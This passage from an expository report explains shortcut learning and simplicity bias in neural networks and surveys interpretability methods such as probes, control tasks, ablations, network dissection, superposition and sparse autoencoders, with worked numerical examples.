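where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and c is the average number of bits needed to specify an item's label when the rule is known.

Suppose the colour of a handwritten digit gives the right label in 90% of cases and its shape in 98%. The values of c are then 0.47 and 0.14. If the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule 5,000, the total lengths are:

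| Training items | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 5,141 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 6,414 bits |
| 100,000 | 47,000 bits | 19,144 bits |

The shape rule becomes the shorter description at about 15,000 items. If the colour rule were right in only 80% of cases, this would happen at about 8,400 items. If both rules were always right, colour would win with any amount of data, as the digits did in the experiment with vehicles.

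Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high numbers. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape. In a second test, the images carried small watermarks, with a different set of patterns for each source of images. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but using them required memorizing many patterns. Networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Extra data can therefore also lead a network away from the feature that people want it to use.

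The predicted and observed switching points were strongly correlated (0.976) across all versions of the tests, but the theory doesn't explain why colour is simpler than shape. Marty and colleagues estimated L from how much data a network needed to learn each feature on its own, so their measure of simplicity already includes the network's bias toward some features. Real networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

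Shah and colleagues' results with artificial features are harder for this account to explain. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex features when these were the only ones, yet they kept using a simple feature that was right 95% of the time. The theory may still be able to explain this. The simple feature left 10% of the labels completely uncertain, so a perfect rule would save only 0.1 bits per item, and the networks might have needed much more data to switch to the complex features.

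The theory also assumes that training finds the shortest description, but training may end before it does. Paren trained transformers on features similar to the hard ones above and found that, with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct items could lower the final accuracy. In one comparison, a larger transformer that saw each of 240,000 items about 21 times did worse than a smaller one that saw each of 8,000 items about 320 times, even though the larger one trained for twice as many steps. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the number of items reduced the disadvantage of having more items but did not eliminate it.

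The feature a network relies on can also change during a single training run. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that networks trained on coloured digits learned the colour first, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the label. Training with smaller batches made them rely on colour less.

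### Is the preference for simple features inevitable?

Some common remedies do not remove the preference for simple features. Shah and colleagues found that combining the predictions of several networks did not help much, because every network had learned the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, also left the complex features unused.

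Changing the units can have a larger effect. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a curve made of short straight segments, whose heights they learned from data. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed. An outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on items held out from training, and the process repeated with new starting weights.

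The learned curves were hardly better than ReLUs for classifying images. A search that started from a ReLU ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The learned curves did clearly better for predicting numerical values and for data in tables, and the networks that used them computed less smooth functions. Teney and colleagues also report that different curves can steer a network towards different features in images with shortcuts. The preference for simple features therefore depends partly on the choice of activation function. But to pick a curve that leads to the intended feature, someone has to know which feature that is, and the original training labels may not show it.

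Which feature a network uses also depends on how it is trained. Yunis reports overcoming shortcuts in simple settings by training networks in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent. Networks from late rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs than networks from early rounds. For language models, several related methods for making networks differ did no better than starting them from different random weights.

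Architectures also differ in how strongly they favour simple features. Paren's transformers learned better from noisy labels than simpler networks without attention, but had more trouble with complex features that were highly predictive. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings. Still, it illustrates that a preference for simplicity can help by making a network less likely to fit noise.

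### Correct labels, different category

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a version of the image-pair experiment with ten kinds of object. During training, each kind always appeared with the same digit, and the labels named the objects. In the test images, digits and objects were paired at random, and the network's answers matched the digits about 99% of the time. On the training set, sorting by digit gave the same answers as sorting by object.

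A network can thus sort every training item correctly and still have learned a different category from the one its labels were meant to teach. It may have abstracted well, keeping what goes with the digit and discarding the rest. Testing it on new items from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because the digit and the object go together in those items too.

Including some items in which the features disagree can correct this. Take the unit with amplitudes of 3 and 1 again, and suppose that the label always follows the smaller feature while the larger one is wrong in 5% of items. After one step, the unit gets exactly those items wrong. They now produce most of the error, so training gradually shifts weight to the smaller feature, and after about 23 steps the unit sorts every item correctly.

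A linear unit with two inputs has no other way to fit the exceptions. A large network can memorize them and keep using the larger feature for everything else, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues fitted their ambiguous items. It would then have perfect training accuracy but still rely on the shortcut for new items.

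## How can one test whether a network represents a category?

A network that sorts bird photographs by the water in the background can score the same as one that sorts them by the bird. Researchers can examine the internal representations to tell the two apart, but "the network represents waterbirds" can mean several things. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest, with the usual test for each.

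| Claim | Usual test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Membership is readable from the representation | Train a probe | The probe may do work that we credit to the network |
| Members are closer to each other than to non-members | Measure distances or look for clusters | Another feature that goes with membership may cause the grouping |
| Some part of the layer responds to members and only to members | Count correct responses and false alarms | The test items may include too few non-members |
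| The network uses that part in its decisions | Change the part and observe the output | The change may do general damage, or another part may make up for it |

### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on items whose membership they know and record each item's representation in one layer. They keep the network's weights fixed and train a small classifier, often a single logistic unit, on these representations. They then test the classifier on new items. If a logistic unit does well, the layer contains information about membership in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

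A probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned the category, because researchers supply the labels used to train the probe. In the toy category, a probe trained on the ten raw features would sort every item correctly without the network. The matching problem is more informative because no weighted sum of the raw features solves it, but a weighted sum of the two hidden activations does. The hidden layer must therefore have computed part of the solution. However, a probe with its own hidden layer could solve the problem from the raw features, so its success would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

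Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on control labels, which they made by giving each word a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeping it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Memorization also works on new sentences, because most of their words occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control labels.

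| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control labels, so it mostly adds capacity to memorize. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help the probe predict both the real tags and the control labels.

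Control labels also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one control label, so the control task rewards pure memorization and hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control task rated one probe least selective even though it had appeared the most selective on other tests. A representation that preserves a word's identity makes any fixed label for that word readable, even a random one, so low selectivity can reflect the contents of the representation as well as the power of the probe.

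Control labels can reveal that a probe is memorizing, but they don't show which information was already easy to read before training. To test for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, and measure how much better the probe does on the trained network. The baseline can be high, because random weights mix up the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. As described earlier, Hermann and Lampinen could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks.

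Neither comparison rules out the possibility that the probe relies on a shortcut. If most of the waterbirds in its training set have water behind them, the probe may detect the water instead of the bird, so it needs to be tested on waterbirds against land and landbirds against water. Low accuracy doesn't establish that the network fails to represent the category, since the probe may be too simple or trained on too few examples.

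### Distances, clusters and plots

A probe needs only one useful direction, so it can succeed even if members lie far apart in every other direction. To find out how a layer arranges the items overall, researchers compute the distance between every pair of representations and put the results in a similarity matrix. For the two-unit layer from the beginning of this report, the distances are:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
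|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| A2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| B1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average distance is 1.5 within a category and 2.2 between categories, so the layer separates the items by category. It also separates them, much more weakly, by the irrelevant feature 3. If we group A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the average distance is 1.93 within groups and 1.99 between them. A smaller average distance within a category is therefore not enough to show that the layer represents the category. One also has to compare the category with other ways of grouping the same items, for example by shuffling the labels many times and checking how often the shuffled labels give an equally large difference.

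Even a large difference may come from something other than the category. Photographs of fish are often blue, so a layer that arranges photographs by colour will put many fish together. Conversely, easy features can dominate the distances and hide a category that the network computes perfectly.

Clustering groups items without using their labels. The k-means method, for example, starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied it to an image network trained on CIFAR-10 in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They treated each cluster centre as a direction and scored it by how similar the five images that activated it most strongly were to one another. By this measure, the cluster directions were easier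 to interpret than single units.

When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks, the cluster directions again scored higher than the single units. This is plausibly because images that look alike produce similar activations even with random weights, and k-means groups them together. To show that training has organized the layer by category, one would therefore need to find that clusters match the category better in the trained network than in the untrained one, not just that they score higher than single units.

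Papers often support claims about categories with a two-dimensional plot in which each class forms a separate coloured cluster. Such plots are weak evidence because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. At most three points on a flat page can be equally far from one another. After complete neural collapse, the means of ten classes are all equally far apart, so any two-dimensional plot of them must wrongly show some classes as closer together than others. t-SNE preserves larger distances poorly, so the gaps between its clusters mean little, and different settings can produce different plots.

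A plot can also hide a category that a probe could decode perfectly. If lighting and camera angle account for the first two principal components, a plot of those components may not show the category. Plots are more useful for suggesting patterns to test in the full space, as when Yang and colleagues used clusters from a t-SNE plot as labels for a probe.

### Precision and recall

A stronger claim is that one part of the layer, such as a unit or a direction, responds to members of the category and to nothing else. Recall is the share of members that the part responds to, and precision is the share of its responses that are to members.

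Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs contains 100 cats. A unit's activation exceeds some threshold for 90 of the cats, so its recall is 90%. It also exceeds the threshold for 5% of the other 9,900 photographs, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 responses are to cats, so its precision is about 15%. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the unit could respond to no more than 10 of the other photographs.

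In a test set with 100 cats and 100 other photographs, the same unit would respond to 90 cats and 5 others, for a precision of 95%. Precision therefore means little unless one knows how common the category is in the test set. Precision also depends on the threshold for counting a response. People often interpret a unit by looking at the few images that activate it most, which amounts to measuring precision at a very high threshold. The unit may also respond more weakly to a wide mixture of things, or ignore most members of the category.

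The result of a test also depends on the choice of non-members. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) measures how strongly each unit's activation is associated with a concept, using mutual information scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then divides this value by the sum of the unit's values for all the concepts on a list, and calls the result selectivity, though this is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's. Suppose a unit scores 0.2 for heart disease and 0.02 for every other diagnosis. Its selectivity is 0.30 if the list has 24 diagnoses but 0.03 if it has 354, although the unit is the same.

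Knauer and colleagues tested TabPFN, a network for data in tables, on emergency department records. They compared each of the 4,608 units in its 24 layers with as many as 354 diagnoses at a time, or about 1.6 million pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, about 80,000 of these pairs would seem related by chance. They therefore shuffled the diagnoses among the patients and corrected for the number of comparisons. Fewer than 1% of the units responded both strongly and selectively to a diagnosis. The rest of the network may still have contained such information, since a combination of units can respond to a category when no single unit does.

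### Changing the representation

To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers change a representation partway through the network and let the later layers run as usual. They can remove a direction w from a representation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the two-unit layer, removing the direction (1, 0) moves A1 from (0.96, 0.76) to (0, 0.76). B1 ends up at the same point, so the later layers can't distinguish them. Removing (0, 1) doesn't change the output if the output unit ignores the second hidden unit, even though a probe could read feature 3 perfectly from that unit. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this kind of test to a language model and found that high probe accuracy for a linguistic property did not mean the model used the property to predict words.

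Researchers can also add a direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is often the average representation of members minus that of non-members, and α sets the strength of the change. If the network uses the direction of v, adding enough of v should make the network treat a non-member as a member. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a direction found with one set of items may not work on another. Adding the vector may also affect several properties at once, so success alone doesn't reveal the mechanism.

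A third option is to copy activations from one item to another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counted black shapes in simple images. A vision transformer has a representation for each patch of the image and a summary representation from which it produces the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the representation of a patch containing a shape. Yet replacing that representation with one from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged, which shows that the network no longer used the information there.

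In the middle layers, probes read the count from these patches poorly, but copying a patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. A network can therefore use information that a probe hardly detects, so the four claims don't form a strict order. Huang and Chang suggest that the patches were still passing the count to the summary in the middle layers and had nothing left to add by the last layers. They tested only 20 pairs of images and one network, and they call this explanation preliminary.

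### When an intervention fails

An intervention along a probe's direction can fail because the probe found a poor direction, even if the network represents the property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B. They chose this property because earlier work had found a direction for it that affects the model's answers. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's and measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on squared weights read birth years less accurately, but intervening along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained to change the answer reduced it to 6.4.

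The reason is that the probe's weight on each principal component of the representation is

covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year. Another has a variance of 0.000001 and no real connection to birth year, but in a sample of 8,000 people, chance gives it a covariance of about 0.000011. Without a penalty, each weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so the weights are 0.5 and 11, and the probe's direction lies almost entirely along a component that hardly varies. The penalty that worked best for Emneby and colleagues adds 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the weights to 0.22 and 0.000009.

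Even with a good direction, a failed intervention doesn't rule out that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues note that the network may contain a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way, and that removal is often incomplete.

### Checking for side effects

If removing a direction changes the output, the cause may be general damage rather than the loss of the category. A simple control is to remove random directions. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) took a model that did arithmetic and removed the directions that carried the value of the result. Removing the same amount of information along random directions left the model's accuracy at 100%, which suggests that it needed the value in particular. But a random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions carries on average only 1/4,000 of the variance, so removing it may do little damage in any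 network. A stricter control removes a direction that carries as much variance as the target.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when judging factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to divide its representations into many parts. Some parts (shared) strongly affected both a truth probe and the model's choice between "True" and "False", while others (probe-only) mainly affected the probe. Removing the shared parts flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number of probe-only parts flipped 6%, and removing random parts flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal had not made its output incoherent.

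The random parts hardly affected any of the model's output probabilities, which makes them a weak control. The comparison with the probe-only parts is more informative, but the difference was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the parts, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%.

Researchers sometimes can't remove one property from a network without affecting others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could read spatial information from part of the BAGEL model, but removing one or even sixteen directions did not affect spatial tasks more than others. The paper concludes that this information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

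Untrained networks are a useful control here too. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that if researchers allow a complicated enough mapping between a network's activations and the variables in their explanation, even a network with random weights can appear to follow that explanation.

### When does information count as a representation?

So far, this report has used "representation" to mean a list of activations. Philosophers and scientists disagree about when such activations stand for something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate and identifies three concepts of representation.

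The most permissive concept of representation requires only that a state carry information about something. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement. This concept leaves no room for mistakes, because a brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces correctly represents "face or outlet". A second concept requires the information to be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. If the goal is to recognize people, the response to an outlet is an error. Baker and colleagues place linear probes and similarity matrices at this level, because these methods test whether information is usable but not whether anything uses it. The third concept requires that the state affect what the system does.

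Baker and colleagues don't choose among the three, arguing that they suit different kinds of research. Others, especially in philosophy, say that a system represents information only if it uses that information causally. On that view, the last-layer patches in the counting network don't represent the number of shapes, however well a probe can read it. Baker and colleagues point out that this excludes information a system has stored but can't use yet, such as a foreign phrase someone has memorized without understanding it. The network trained on five merged labels is a similar case, because it kept a difference between dogs and airplanes.

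Baker and colleagues also report a more radical objection, that scientists impose talk of representations on the brain from their own perspective. They reply that scientists often use only decoders that the brain could itself implement. The objection has some force against probes, since the researcher chooses the labels, but less against interventions, because whether the output changes doesn't depend on how anyone describes the network.

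Changing part of a network still leaves open what that part represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers attempts to catch prey, but they still debate whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Likewise, if a unit responds to water and causes the answer "waterbird", one could say that it represents water correctly or waterbirds badly. Removing the unit doesn't show which description is right. The choice depends on which photographs activate the unit and on what we take the network's task to be.

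## Do single units or directions inside a network stand for categories?

The most famous candidate for a unit that stands for a category is a "cat neuron" in a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder whose loss also penalised hidden activity, which favours weights that describe each image with only a few active groups of units.

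After training, Le and colleagues tested every unit as a detector. For cats, they used 10,000 photographs of cat faces and 18,409 other photographs, so always answering "no" would be right 64.8% of the time. A unit answered "yes" when its activation exceeded a threshold, and they kept the best of 20 thresholds. They also tested 100,000 patches of training images as simple templates.

| Detector | Human faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
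|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best template | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The untrained network had just as many units to choose from, so picking the best unit and threshold can't by itself explain the result. The content of the videos mattered too. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a face-detection program found a face, the best face unit reached only 72.5%, slightly less than the best template.

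Still, the cat neuron is a poor cat detector. It was 10 points more accurate than always answering "no," so its correct responses to cats outnumbered its false alarms by about 2,840. If it responded to 6,000 of the 10,000 cats, for example, it must also have responded to about 3,160 other photographs, so about 66% of its responses were to cats. In a collection where only 1% of the photographs show cats, the same response rates would bring that share down to about 3%. The unit does tend to respond more strongly to cat faces than to other things, and it learned to do so without labels.

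### Matching units to parts of photographs

Le and colleagues searched for a unit that matched a given category, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each unit with a long list of categories. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. For most of these, the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

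The method works on convolutional networks, which apply the same unit at every position of an image, so that each unit produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared this area with the area labelled as, say, "lamp":

overlap score = area in both / area in either

Network Dissection counted a unit as a detector for a concept if their overlap score exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the unit and the concept each cover 0.5% of the total image area, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the area marked by the unit belongs to the concept. Marking positions at random would give 0.5%, so the match is better than chance, but calling such a unit a "lamp detector" overstates how closely it matches lamps.

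In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize scenes, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people had found interpretable, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written for the same units.

The number of concepts that match a unit depends on the network and on the list of concepts tested. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a larger network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 of the 1,825 concepts on their list: 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts on the original list could be matched to any unit. But a concept without its own unit may still be readable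 from a combination of units.

Many of the matched objects were not among the training labels. The scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet one unit responded to airplanes. On photographs from ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training, a threshold on this unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), an earlier study in which people labelled the units by hand, found more object units in a network trained on scenes than in one trained on objects. One explanation is that recognizing a scene such as a kitchen involves recognizing several objects, so objects are useful intermediate categories.

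### Are the units special?

Finding an airplane unit would mean little if every direction in the layer were as easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating a layer of 256 units, replacing each with a weighted sum of all 256. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated layer contained the same information and supported the same classifications. But its units matched 80% fewer concepts. Directions that match human categories are therefore uncommon, and training had aligned an unusual number of them with single units.

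In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that single units may be interpretable because an activation function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own directions different from all others. In a layer without such a function, later layers can undo any rotation of the activations, so there is no reason to expect single units to be interpretable.

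Labels also made a difference in the 2017 comparison. Networks trained without labels, for example to colour grey photographs or put pieces of an image back in place, developed many texture units but relatively few object units. The colouring network had almost no colour units, since its inputs contained no colour. These networks were small by current standards. But in 2020, Bau and colleagues found object units in a generative adversarial network that had learned, without labels, to turn random numbers into realistic pictures of kitchens. One layer had 19 units that matched whole objects, such as ovens, and 41 that matched parts of objects.

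### Removing units

A match with a labelled region doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues therefore set units of the scene network to zero and measured how well it could still tell each kind of scene from all others, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
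| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene by only 0.7 points. Across scenes, removing the 20 units most important to each one reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

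Bau and colleagues had chosen these units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on the training images, rather than by the concepts they matched. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each scene. These units detect snow and trees, which is consistent with the network using them for that purpose, but the accuracy scores alone don't show that it does.

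The generator gives more direct evidence because we can see how its pictures change when units are turned off or on. Removing 20 tree units from a network that generated outdoor church scenes eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network also filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, for example in place of a window, but not to the sky.

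### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units have no single interpretation. Elhage and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They note that some units in image networks clearly detect one thing, such as a curve, but that such units seem rare in large language models.

Their explanation, superposition, is that a layer can represent more features than it has units if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. To study this, they trained small networks that squeeze a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer and then try to restore it:

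h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Suppose there are three features but only two hidden units, and the directions have length 1 and are 120° apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature from a point in the plane, the network multiplies the point by the feature's direction and adds up the products. Any two of the three directions have an overlap of −0.5, so each feature disturbs the readings of the other two. This disturbance is called interference. With b = 0, the readings are:

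| Features present | Point in the plane | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are present, both readings are half as large as they should be, and when all three are present, the three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature occurs in 5% of items, independently of the others, only about 5% of the items with any feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each feature occurs in half the items.

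Both hidden units are polysemantic here. The first unit's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second responds to features 2 and 3 in opposite ways. The three features would be hard to find by looking at one unit at a time, even though each has its own direction in the plane.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units and five features of differing importance. When features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, much as PCA might. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

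In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of 0.31, which the ReLU does not remove but a negative bias b can. If the directions have length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, a feature with a value of 1 gives a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The same bias also removes a weakly present feature with a value of 0.3.

Larger layers have room for many more features because the number of directions that overlap only slightly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If 50 features with such directions are present at once, their interference adds up to about 0.22, compared with a reading of 1 for a feature that is present.

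Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic units also don't prove superposition, since a network could have them simply because the directions that stand for concepts don't line up with its units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer, most of its units no longer matched a concept, even though the layer had no more directions than before.

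### Sparse autoencoders

If categories correspond to directions that don't line up with units, one needs some way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the representations of the first. Unlike the autoencoders described earlier, it usually has far more hidden units than inputs, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. For a representation h, it computes

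f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

and its loss is

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures how well the autoencoder reproduces h, and the second is the penalty. Each column of W_d is a direction in the original layer. If every column has length 1, f₁, f₂ and so on are the amounts of each direction that the autoencoder adds together to rebuild h. A larger λ leads to fewer active directions but a worse reconstruction.

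The autoencoder is trained without labels for its directions, so researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from Anthropic. Their three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, and in each autoencoder fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

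Many of the directions were easy to interpret. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and some responded to the same thing in different languages and in images as well as text. Others were more abstract, such as separate directions for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise (Willison, 2024). The researchers could also increase the activation of a direction and let the rest of the model run. Doing this with the bridge direction made the model keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*).

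So the model could use this direction to affect its output. But the strongest activations don't show how many members of a category a direction misses, and there is reason to expect that it misses some.

### A specific direction can take over members of a general category

Suppose a layer represents every animal with a direction a, and dogs also have a direction d at right angles to it. Both have length 1. An animal that isn't a dog is then at a, and a dog is at a + d. A sparse autoencoder could learn a and d, which we would read as "animal" and "dog", or it could learn a and the combined direction (a + d)/√2.

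| Directions learned | Activations for another animal | Activations for a dog | Penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reproduce every representation perfectly, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The hidden unit for a only needs a weight vector of a − d, which makes its total 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs.

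A sparse autoencoder can learn one direction for dogs and another that responds to every animal except dogs. The second looks like an "animal" direction, because everything that activates it is an animal. Its precision is perfect, but if a tenth of the animals in the data are dogs, its recall is only 90%. If cats, horses and other common animals also had their own directions, recall would fall further, and the "animal" direction might respond only to animals too rare to have one. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called absorption, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

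One can reply that the original network still represents dogs as a + d, and a probe could read "animal" from the layer perfectly. The category can also be recovered from the autoencoder, where something is an animal if either the "animal" or the "dog" direction is active. It would be a mistake to treat one direction as the whole category, or to remove that direction, see that the network's answers about dogs don't change, and conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as animals. Absorption is most likely when categories are nested, as everyday categories usually are.

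### Would another training run find the same directions?

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites earlier findings that the same sparse autoencoder can learn very different directions when it starts from different random weights, so "increase the activation of this concept" can mean a different change to the network depending on which autoencoder was trained. If directions stand for the categories a network uses, two autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same ones.

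More data may not solve the problem. In a small example from their paper, representations come in only two kinds, u and v, which are equally common. One explanation is that concept c always produces u and concept d always produces v. Another is that concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while concept b occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. This also makes u and v equally common, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. When v appears, d is certainly present under the first explanation, but a and b are equally likely under the second. No amount of data on u and v can show which explanation is correct.

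Squires and Ravikumar therefore ask which assumptions make the concepts unique. They consider assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and about how they produce the representations. Their theorem states that the concepts are unique if the only changes to them that preserve both kinds of assumption are harmless, such as renaming the concepts.

In a standard example, a layer represents two independent concepts, but their values may have been rotated by any angle. If both concepts have normal distributions with the same spread, the points form a round cloud. Any pair of perpendicular axes then gives two independent values, so nothing distinguishes the true axes. If each concept is either +1 or −1, the points are the corners of a square. Axes rotated by 45° from the true ones give values of √2, 0 or −√2, and whenever one value is nonzero, the other is zero. These values are not independent,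 so they cannot be the original concepts.

Squires and Ravikumar show that their theorem recovers several known results of this kind. But independence is a bad assumption for categories, since being a bird implies being an animal. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the distribution of representations, so even where the concepts are unique, it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder trained on a finite sample will find them.

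### Untrained networks and simpler methods

Another objection is that even untrained networks have readable directions, as in the k-means experiment of Klindt and colleagues described earlier. The cat neuron fared better in a comparison with an untrained network, whose best unit reached only 66.0%. That test required a unit to pick out one category. Klindt and colleagues instead scored how much a direction's top five images resembled one another, so five blue photographs would score well.

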